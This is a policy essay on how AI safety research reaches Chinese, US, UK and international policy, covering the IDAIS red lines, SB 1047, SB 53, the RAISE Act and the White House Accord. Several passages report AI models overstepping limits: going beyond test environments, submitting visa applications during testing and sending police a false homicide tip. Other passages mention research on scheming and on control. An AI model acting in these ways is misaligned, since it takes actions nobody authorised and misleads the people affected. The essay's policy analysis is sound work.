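Chinese researchers published nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months before May 2024, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Eleven groups wrote a large share of them. The work covered topics including making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for "power-seeking". Other Chinese scientists wrote surveys of alignment methods and built SALAD-Bench, which tests language models for risks such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation.

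Shanghai AI Laboratory has one of the broadest programmes. Its director, Zhou Bowen, proposes a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve at the same rate as capability. In 2025 the laboratory and Concordia published a framework for managing severe risks, with red lines that models must not cross and early warning indicators. A companion report assessed 18 models against both, in areas including cyberattacks, scheming and self-replication. The laboratory is also trying to formally verify code that AI agents write.

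Much of this work resembles that of METR or Apollo Research. But the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese evaluations cover political dangers as well as technical ones. Some CnAISDA members test whether a model's answers could harm China's image. Rules from 2023 also require companies to assess their models mainly for politically sensitive content. A model can therefore do well in a Chinese safety evaluation partly because it censors its answers.

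Loss of control, the central worry of many Western institutes, has had a lower priority in China. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but ranked it medium to low because it seemed unlikely in the near term. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, however, Zeng, Guan and colleagues call for clear limits to prevent AI from threatening human existence. In September 2026, Concordia also reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk.

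Chinese and Western experts also disagree about open models, which anyone can download and modify. Many leading Chinese developers release such models. Yoshua Bengio fears that more capable open models could enable catastrophic misuse. Fu Ying replied that open models may be easier to misuse, but that their transparency helps people find problems.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

In unofficial dialogues, which diplomats call Track II, scientists or former officials from rival states meet without negotiating for their governments. The best-known dialogue on loss of control of AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Its four founders are Yao, Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The non-profit FAR.AI organised the first meeting together with Russell's Center for Human-Compatible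 AI and the Ditchley Foundation. The Safe AI Forum, which began as a FAR.AI project, has run the later meetings with local partners.

Most participants are senior academics. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, 19 people signed the first statement and 32 signed the Shanghai statement in 2025. Employees of Anthropic and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI, ByteDance and Stepfun have signed at least one statement. The Shanghai signatories also included two people from a research academy under China's industry ministry.

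The scientists usually meet among themselves first. In Venice, for example, they spent a day discussing early warnings, government institutes and ways to verify compliance, and based a statement in English and Chinese on these discussions. They then presented the finished text to policymakers and to Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. In Beijing they presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", though this did not commit them to anything. Keeping officials out of the drafting lets scientists write more boldly, but it means that no government has agreed to the result.

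The first statement, from Ditchley Park in October 2023, appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The statement asked governments to register models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to require outside audits. Developers would have to shut down a system and all its copies if it crossed any of a set of red lines, which the statement did not list. It also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

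**Beijing, March 2024.** IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supplied five:

- **Replication and improvement:** no system should make copies or better versions of itself unless people have explicitly approved this and helped.
- **Power:** no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction.
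- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

No one can enforce words such as "unduly" and "substantially" without a way to measure them. The rule on cyberattacks also prohibits an ability, even if a model never uses it. The hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos plausibly cross that line, but no government has treated this as a breach.

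IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, focused on enforcement. It proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to a red line. If a model crossed a threshold, its developer would have to present a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince scientists that the design was safe. Governments would report incidents, make contingency plans and help pay for research into verifying one another's claims.

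The July 2025 statement from Shanghai warned that some existing AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. Earlier statements had treated loss of control as a future danger. The Shanghai statement called for red lines that outsiders could verify, an international body to coordinate standards, and research on systems that are safe by design.

The fifth IDAIS meeting, held in London in 2026, concentrated on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Participants predicted that within a year, groups with minimal technical skill would have some cyberattack abilities previously limited to states. They treated loss of control as only one of several longer-term challenges. The US and Chinese governments should find misuse easier to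 discuss than limits on their own companies' models, because terrorists and criminals threaten both countries.

### Whether the statements influenced official texts

The clearest echoes are in the document that CnAISDA distributed at its Paris launch, which Singer and colleagues reprint.

| Subject | IDAIS statements, 2024 | CnAISDA document, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" (Beijing) | "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models" |
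| Scientific agreement | "build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" (Venice) | "establish scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" |
| Warnings | "set early-warning thresholds" (Venice) | "set early warning thresholds" |
| Politics | cooperation is "achievable despite geopolitical tensions" (Venice) | "strong willingness toward cooperation" on safety "despite geopolitical tensions" |

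The Chinese version of the document is even closer to the Beijing statement, because it refers to the means to curb "distribution" rather than "proliferation". The texts are similar because the same people were involved. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, whose dean is Yao, hosted the launch, and both men had signed the Beijing and Venice statements. They had apparently brought the language of the dialogues into a government-supported body, though not into law or Party policy.

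The evidence of influence on the Party's top leadership is weaker. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials, held a study session on AI and called for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". This resembles the Venice proposals, but the terms are general enough to have come from elsewhere. The demand that AI remain under human control had also appeared in Chinese official texts since 2021, two years before the first dialogue, and a committee chaired by Xue wrote it.

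Zhang says in FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, "including China", have used the statements as a reference for their policies. But Zhang is one of the founders and does not name any document. Singer and colleagues also think CnAISDA's leading figures may be influencing the leadership. They also have a stake, since the Carnegie Endowment lists Singer as a convener of unofficial US–Chinese dialogues and its president signed the Venice statement.

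No American official text is known to have borrowed in a comparable way. At the Paris summit where CnAISDA appeared, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". The main joint commitment came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). None of the five red lines covers such decisions. Official talks in Geneva that May and a separate unofficial dialogue on AI and national security are likelier sources of the commitment. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a participant discusses that dialogue's seven years of meetings.

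The dialogues' influence on governments is harder to judge in a later case. The Venice statement proposed incident reporting between governments, and in July 2025 Concordia, Carnegie and groups at Oxford and Tsinghua held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries were exploring a system to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The scientists had proposed the idea earlier, but governments have used hotlines since the Cold War, and the hacking incidents of 2026 gave them reason enough to want one.

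### What critics doubt

The signatories cannot bind a government or a company. Supporters can reply that unofficial participants are free to propose things that a diplomat would first have to clear with a ministry. But Xue and Fu have long-standing ties to the Chinese government, while Bengio and Russell have much less obvious influence on the Trump administration. A proposal may therefore reach officials in Beijing without reaching those in Washington.

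Critics also suspect China of joining AI talks for show. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports the fear that Beijing will use engagement as "performative cover" for complaints about American export controls. Beijing sent foreign ministry officials rather than technical experts to lead its side in Geneva. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, does not expect good-faith negotiation on safety and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure. These criticisms concern official talks, but they also matter for unofficial dialogues whose Chinese members depend on the government's tolerance.

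Some Chinese scientists seem sincere. Yao told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", a remark that was probably not meant only for foreigners. The government may still have other motives for giving these scientists a platform.

Talks can also provide intelligence. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) see this as an advantage because Washington learns about Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. China can learn about American ones in the same way. The risk depends on what the talks cover. A statement about red lines reveals very little, whereas joint tests of unreleased models could help a rival improve its own.

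### The record of the Pugwash conferences

Even sincere participants cannot promise that their governments will comply, which makes verification very important. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likens IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, which shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. The comparison is useful, though it comes from a sympathetic source, since *Noema*'s publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice meeting.

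The Pugwash conferences began in 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in a Canadian village of that name. They had no mandate either, and the Soviet participants needed their government's approval. In 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee published an analysis that treated the conferences as an outlet for Soviet propaganda.

The following year, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London proposed sealed automatic stations that would detect underground nuclear tests by their vibrations. The Soviet government accepted a few such stations in principle, but the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Their 1963 treaty therefore left underground tests legal and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. The scientists had helped work out what could be verified, though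 the Cuban missile crisis probably did more to make the leaders want a treaty.

American scientists also used Pugwash and related meetings to argue that missile defences would accelerate the arms race. Soviet leaders at first rejected this argument, then accepted strict limits on the defences in a 1972 treaty. The scientists' influence is difficult to separate from the cost of the defences and the leaders' own calculations. The treaty came 15 years after the first Pugwash conference. IDAIS is three years old, so its lack of a treaty does not show that it has failed, though AI may leave less time to reach one.

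Verification is also harder for AI. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion without the government's cooperation, but training a dangerous model can look from outside like ordinary work in a data centre. The Venice statement suggests audits, software records and devices on AI chips, all of which require cooperation or access. Governments owned the nuclear weapons that Pugwash discussed, but companies build most frontier models, so a dialogue among professors needs to persuade companies as well as governments.

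### The dispute over copied models

Unofficial dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists became more difficult in 2026 because of a dispute over distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Fudan University, Anthropic warned in May that Chinese laboratories could come within months of American models by combining distillation with foreign computing power and gaps in export controls. In September, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

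Official contact continued after the accusations. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to start a government dialogue on AI after a two-year gap (Concordia AI, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the leaders' September summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, though American officials had announced plans for an incident line. In November the two countries were still moving ahead with the dialogue and the emergency channel, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

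The effect of the September accusations on scientists is less clear. The London dialogue and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, to which Alibaba employees contributed, both came before the accusations. Technical cooperation already faced obstacles, since the United States restricts exports to BAAI and members of Congress have proposed limits on joint AI research.

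The dispute will probably harm joint work on scheming the most. Researchers who test for scheming want to read a model's full written reasoning, but that reasoning is also very useful for training a copy of the model. An American company that hides it from customers for this reason is unlikely to show it to a laboratory in Beijing or Shanghai. Scientists don't need such access to discuss how to protect a power grid or report an incident.

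## How research reaches national law and policy

The institutes' research reaches the people who write laws in four main ways. Institute researchers take government jobs, foundations pay fellows to work for politicians, experts advise officials or work for them under contract, and advocacy groups close to the institutes sponsor bills.

The best example of a research idea becoming law is a scheme for AI companies' safety policies that METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed in 2023. California, New York and Illinois have made parts of it law, but the parts that would have restricted the companies most are weaker or missing in those laws.

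### Researchers who take government jobs

In April 2024 the US government's AI Safety Institute hired Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. Christiano had founded ARC and pioneered outside evaluation of AI models by starting the team that became METR. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes his government job as designing and running tests of frontier models, especially for abilities that matter to national security.

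The news site VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, reported that staff at the institute's parent agency had threatened to resign over Christiano's appointment because they feared that his links to effective altruism would compromise its objectivity. Christiano nevertheless stayed on under President Trump, so the institute kept his expertise through a change of government. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

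In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and its safety and security committee, which oversees safety practices across the company. The Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had been appointed to both boards.

The appointment drew criticism. fnnews (2026) reported suspicions that AI companies recruit officials to influence regulation, though it wrongly said Christiano had led the agency. Christiano remains a senior technical adviser to CAISI but will take no part in matters that concern OpenAI or in any model evaluation. This deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, but it also prevents CAISI from using Christiano for the work it originally needed. Christiano, who founded ARC, now helps oversee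 a company whose models ARC's research is meant to make safer.

Governments also recruit from companies. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming research director, and later chief scientist, of the British government institute. At OpenAI in 2018, Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, proposed a training method in which two AI systems debate a question and a person judges who is right. The British institute's alignment team has since worked on the same method.

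These appointments show that governments want the expertise, but they don't show that it changed any policy. Neither government institute can make rules for companies, and ministers may ignore the results of the model tests that scientists run for them.

### Fellows whom foundations pay

The US Congress has few technical experts of its own. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and its offices pay much less than technology companies. Outside organisations therefore pay for scientists and engineers to spend a year or two working in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run such a programme since 1973.

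The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, trains fellows to work on AI and other new technologies and places them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, provided much of its early funding.

In October 2023 Politico investigated this arrangement and reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows, some of them in the offices of senators who were preparing AI legislation. Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination, and towards speculative catastrophes. They also feared that licences for advanced models, which senators were then discussing, would protect the largest developers from competition. Open Philanthropy had personal and financial ties to some of those developers.

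Horizon replied that it did not promote particular policies, that fellows worked for the offices that hosted them, and that its funders did not choose fellows or placements. This is a good answer to the charge that a foundation was giving orders to congressional staff, but it does not fully answer the worry about selection. A programme with this kind of funding will attract many people who already think loss of control is the most important problem in AI and don't need to be told to prioritise it.

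Politico established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but it did not show that a fellow had changed a bill against the wishes of an elected politician. Congress never adopted the licences the critics feared. Still, a member of Congress with only one AI specialist on staff may hear only one side of a technical dispute. Publishing each fellow's funding would help, as would fellowships from other sponsors, provided those sponsors are not all AI companies.

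### Expert advice and state contracts

Experts can influence policy without joining a government. Politico reported in December 2023 that people at RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity.

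The order did not last. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that Trump eliminated Biden's AI policies immediately on returning to office. But the figure of 10^26 operations survived because California legislators had already copied it into a bill, and it later became part of state law. An adviser's contribution, including any weaknesses, can therefore spread beyond the policy it was written for. The number of operations is easy to measure before anyone has tested a model, but it is a crude guide to danger because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing.

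California has used experts more openly. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academics to lead a working group on frontier models: the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their final report, published in June 2025, favoured openness about safety practices, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and third-party assessments. Three months later the state enacted SB 53, a law whose introduction refers to the group's work. It adopted the first three ideas but did little about third-party assessments.

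An institute working under contract has less freedom than an advisory group. The European AI Office pays METR to help assess loss of control, and could not easily use a report on another subject that METR thought more urgent. But METR knows that at least one regulator wants its findings, and officials who commission research have some reason to read it.

### SB 1047 and its sponsors

An organisation can influence the law most directly by helping to write it. In California, it can formally sponsor a bill, which means proposing or promoting the idea while a legislator introduces the text. The legislature names sponsors in its analyses, so sponsorship is much easier to observe than private advice.

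In February 2024 state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California and the youth group Encode Justice. The Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco research non-profit that organised the 2023 statement on extinction. A separate political arm is useful because American law limits how much charities can lobby.

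The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as some modified versions of them. It required their developers to do the following:

- **Planning:** write a safety and security protocol, follow it and publish a redacted copy.
- **Shutdown:** be able to fully shut down a model under their control.
- **Release:** hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.
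- **Audits:** hire an independent auditor every year from 2026.

Under the bill, the state's attorney general could sue, and for the most serious violations a court could impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for repeat violations. Because the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation was at least about $10 million. For a billion-dollar model, it could have reached $100 million.

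OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Li opposed it too, and her main objection was that developers might stop releasing open models if they could be liable for what other people did with them. Anthropic asked for changes and, after Wiener made many of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Critics also pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that could have profited from the demand for safety testing. This was a real conflict of interest, though it had no bearing on whether the audits were a good idea, and Hendrycks gave up his stake that summer.

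The legislature passed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by size and cost. He argued that a small specialised model could be just as dangerous as a large one, which might only do low-risk work such as answering customers' questions. The bill's supporters could reply that new dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the largest models, and that a high threshold spares small companies from regulation.

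Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so the objection about size applies to it too. The law's lighter duties on companies probably did more to make it acceptable to him than any better definition of danger.

### From ARC Evals' proposal to state law

ARC Evals published its proposal in September 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policies". The basic idea was that a developer should not build more capable systems than its safeguards can handle. A policy would have five parts:

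- **Limits:** which test results would show that it was unsafe to continue.
- **Protections:** which safeguards the developer needs at its present level.
- **Evaluation:** how it will notice early signs that a model is approaching a limit.
- **Response:** what it will do if a model passes the limit before the safeguards are ready, including a pause in development.
- **Accountability:** how outsiders can check that the developer has kept its promises.

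For example, a developer might promise that if a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, the developer would train nothing more capable until its security could stop criminals from stealing the model. Unlike a general call for a pause, such a promise allows people who disagree about the danger to agree on the condition, since someone who expects no such model for decades loses nothing by accepting it.

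Siméon Campos, who runs the French institute SaferAI, objected that the policies left out the most important step in ordinary risk management, which is to decide how much risk is acceptable and estimate whether the actual risk exceeds that level. Christiano wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, but hoped they would show regulators what to require.

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy a week before ARC Evals explained the general idea. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and more companies promised safety frameworks at an international summit in Seoul that month. Companies could also revise their policies. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development unilaterally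 if its safeguards fell behind. Both changes reflect the fear of losing ground to a less careful competitor, which is also the usual argument for a law that binds every company.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first such law in the United States. New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, takes effect in January 2027. The table shows how the original idea developed through the vetoed bill into these two laws.

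| | ARC Evals' proposal (2023) | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous capabilities** | Developer names limits in advance | Developer writes a protocol for harms defined in the bill | Developer chooses and publishes its own thresholds | Much the same as SB 53 |
| **If safeguards fall short** | Pause development | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No general duty to stop | No general duty to stop |
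| **Outside verification** | Outsiders can check compliance | Annual independent audit | Developer describes its use of outside assessors | Much the same as SB 53 |
| **Largest penalty** | None, as it is voluntary | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The main duties in both laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under SB 53, such a developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests for them, chooses safeguards and manages risks from models that only its own staff use. This is a success for ARC Evals' idea, because the law now requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

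However, the company still writes the framework. The law defines a catastrophe, roughly as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from one incident, but it does not set the test result at which safeguards must become stricter. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law may even encourage companies to promise less, because breaking a promise can now lead to a fine. Before SB 53, an ambitious promise was good publicity and breaking it had few consequences.

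A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. The final version instead requires a company to explain how it uses outside assessors and to report how far they were involved before a release. A company can comply while giving METR much less access than METR would need to reach a firm conclusion.

The penalties also became much smaller. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that has to publish a framework, and far less for Google or OpenAI. New York's legislature originally passed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of those fines and the ban before signing the act in December 2025, which made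 it much more like SB 53. New York kept a faster deadline for reporting serious incidents, 72 hours rather than California's usual 15 days. It also created an office for AI developers within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and so has experience examining powerful companies.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law resembles the other two, but from 2028 it will also require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit. California had removed this requirement, and no other state has one.

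How much these audits achieve will depend on what the auditors check. If they only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, they cannot object to a framework that requires very little. Ajeya Cotra argues that the field has no agreed standards for auditors, and Illinois has given it until 2028 to develop some. METR and its peers are small, so large consulting firms may take most of the audit contracts unless the institutes grow quickly.

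### The campaign against state laws

Some investors and executives organised to stop laws of this kind. Their super PAC, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.

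Its best argument is that states are the wrong level of government to regulate AI. A developer sells the same model everywhere, so the strictest state effectively makes rules for people who cannot vote there. If fifty states define incidents, audits and dangerous models differently, companies will spend money on lawyers they could have spent on safety or better products. Large companies can afford this more easily than their smaller competitors. The Trump administration agrees. Its fact sheet describes a presidential order signed in December 2025 against an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" caused by differing state laws.

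The state laws do differ in what they require. After a serious incident, a company may soon have to meet one deadline in New York and another in California, and only Illinois will require an audit. But the argument about small companies is weak against these laws, because their main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. The laws have also become more alike, since New York rewrote its act to resemble California's.

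The argument for consistent rules supports a single federal law, not an absence of law. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the committee supported overriding state laws without an equivalent federal standard. Someone who sincerely wanted consistent rules would want Congress to pass a federal standard before overriding state laws.

The committee made an example of Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, by spending $8.2 million against him when he ran for Congress in New York. That was more than a quarter of the $28.4 million it had spent by mid-October 2026. Bores lost the primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the result is a poor guide to voters' views on AI. Bores's defeat could still make other legislators hesitate to sponsor a bill, though this effect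 would be hard to detect.

By then the committee had reported no new donations for the previous quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn a planned $25 million after OpenAI staff protested. The committee and its affiliates still had more than $20 million. Hashim and Irwin attribute the committee's decline partly to the year's incidents with AI agents and to voters who want regulation. They are not entirely detached observers, because they write for *Transformer*, whose reporting on the committee seems to have contributed to the protests.

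Supporters of regulation have political committees too. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave $3 million to a group supporting Wiener's campaign for Congress. Wiener championed AI safety legislation long before the donation, so the money did not buy that position. But Anthropic sells a product that Wiener's laws regulate. Future AI safety bills will come from legislators indebted to one side of the industry or the other.

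### The White House Accord

The Trump administration opposes most new regulation of AI but has asked companies for voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

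*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of protection. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Finally, an independent board committee should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

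Jonas Schuett of GovAI had proposed a similar arrangement for AI developers in 2022, based on the "three lines of defence" that many large companies use to manage risk. But banks had used that approach for years, so the accord's version could easily have come from them. The more obvious cause of the accord was a series of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had gone beyond their test environments.

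The promise of outside evaluation goes further than California or New York law and applies two years earlier than the Illinois audits. But none of the four layers includes a threshold at which a company must stop or a duty to publish what the evaluators find. The accord also creates no legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, and the signatories accepted only that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

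The accord also leaves open who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it sets no qualifications for evaluators and no rules on conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by choosing a demanding evaluator, or by hiring the firm that designed its controls and giving it a narrow question. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the gap is plain from the accord's text. Anthropic has given outsiders more access than most companies have, but Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, still asks whether the arrangement will create meaningful oversight.

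The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company should have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting. SpaceX has replaced xAI on the list of companies.

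This order is odd because the companies must hire an auditor a month before they must have the standards the auditor would check. They have only four weeks to hire one, which favours evaluators they already work with and large firms with staff available. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced in early October, negotiated these dates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its three vice-chairs are Emil Michael, Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which is one of Leading the Future's main donors. The industry can evidently place people in government as well as the institutes can.

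No act of Congress gives the Force authority, but it has still given orders (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traces its first action to an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. Anthropic also disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The Force responded that reporting such incidents and repairing any harm was "not optional" for companies, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*.

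That demand is broader than the reporting duty in SB 53, which mostly concerns deaths, injuries and signs of a greater risk of catastrophe. A false police tip that hurt nobody would probably not have to be reported under that law. But California can fine a company that fails to report, whereas it is unclear what the Force could do beyond using the government's influence in other matters.

The Force adopted its charter in mid-October and started work with a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At its first meeting it commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, and asked Michael to set up a system for reporting incidents. The institutes work mainly on control of models, so the report gives them an opportunity to contribute. Trump said the Force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious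 organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Institutes could take part as public interest groups, but they would be among many groups consulted, and there is no public evidence yet that any of them has influenced the Force's decisions.

### Hiring and funding in Britain

In Britain, the independent institutes' most direct route into government is the AI Security Institute. Besides Irving, it recruited Jade Leung as chief technology officer. She had helped found the Oxford team that became GovAI, then worked at OpenAI. Benjamin Hilton, who has led the institute's alignment work, came from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and encourages people to work on AI safety.

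The UK government has bought expertise from independent institutes since it set up the taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. In September 2023 the taskforce named ARC Evals as a partner in preparing for the AI Safety Summit, and Apollo Research joined soon afterwards. The AI Security Institute now also funds METR and, through the Alignment Project, other outside groups.

It also does research jointly with them. In January 2025, researchers from the institute and Redwood Research published a sketch of a safety case arguing that an AI agent could not do serious harm inside a company even if it tried. The method came from Redwood's work on containing models that nobody fully trusts. Such a partnership lets Redwood show officials its ideas without lobbying, and gives the government methods that would have taken it years to develop.

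Closeness to government also has disadvantages. When a senior researcher moves to the government, an independent institute loses someone who can supervise others. An institute that depends on British grants may also hesitate to criticise how the government tests models. METR limits this risk by having several funders, but a group of five people with one large grant cannot.

In July 2024 the British government announced that it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but by December 2026 it had not introduced a bill. The AI Security Institute has a large team of experts, but it still tests models with the developers' consent and has no law to enforce. California does have a law, but it has no comparable team to check whether companies' frameworks are any good.

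## How research reaches international bodies

National laws apply only within a country's borders, but companies sell frontier models almost everywhere. Institutes have therefore also taken their research to summits, expert panels and the European Union. Most of these can only give advice or record promises. The main exception is the EU, whose AI Act binds any company that sells a model there.

### The AI summits

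Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments negotiated the summit's declaration, but the guests included people from the Alignment Research Center, GovAI, the Center for AI Safety and Concordia AI in Beijing. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the declaration. They agreed that the most capable models carry particular risks, including problems of control, and supported a shared scientific assessment of those risks.

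At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, much as ARC Evals had proposed the year before. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If safeguards could not keep the risk below these thresholds, the company would not develop or release the model.

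The commitments that companies signed in Seoul let them choose their own risk thresholds and carried no penalties. The companies also promised to explain how outsiders, if any, took part in assessing the risks, so a company could comply without involving outsiders as long as it said so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. When Anthropic later weakened its framework, no government could enforce the commitments it had signed.

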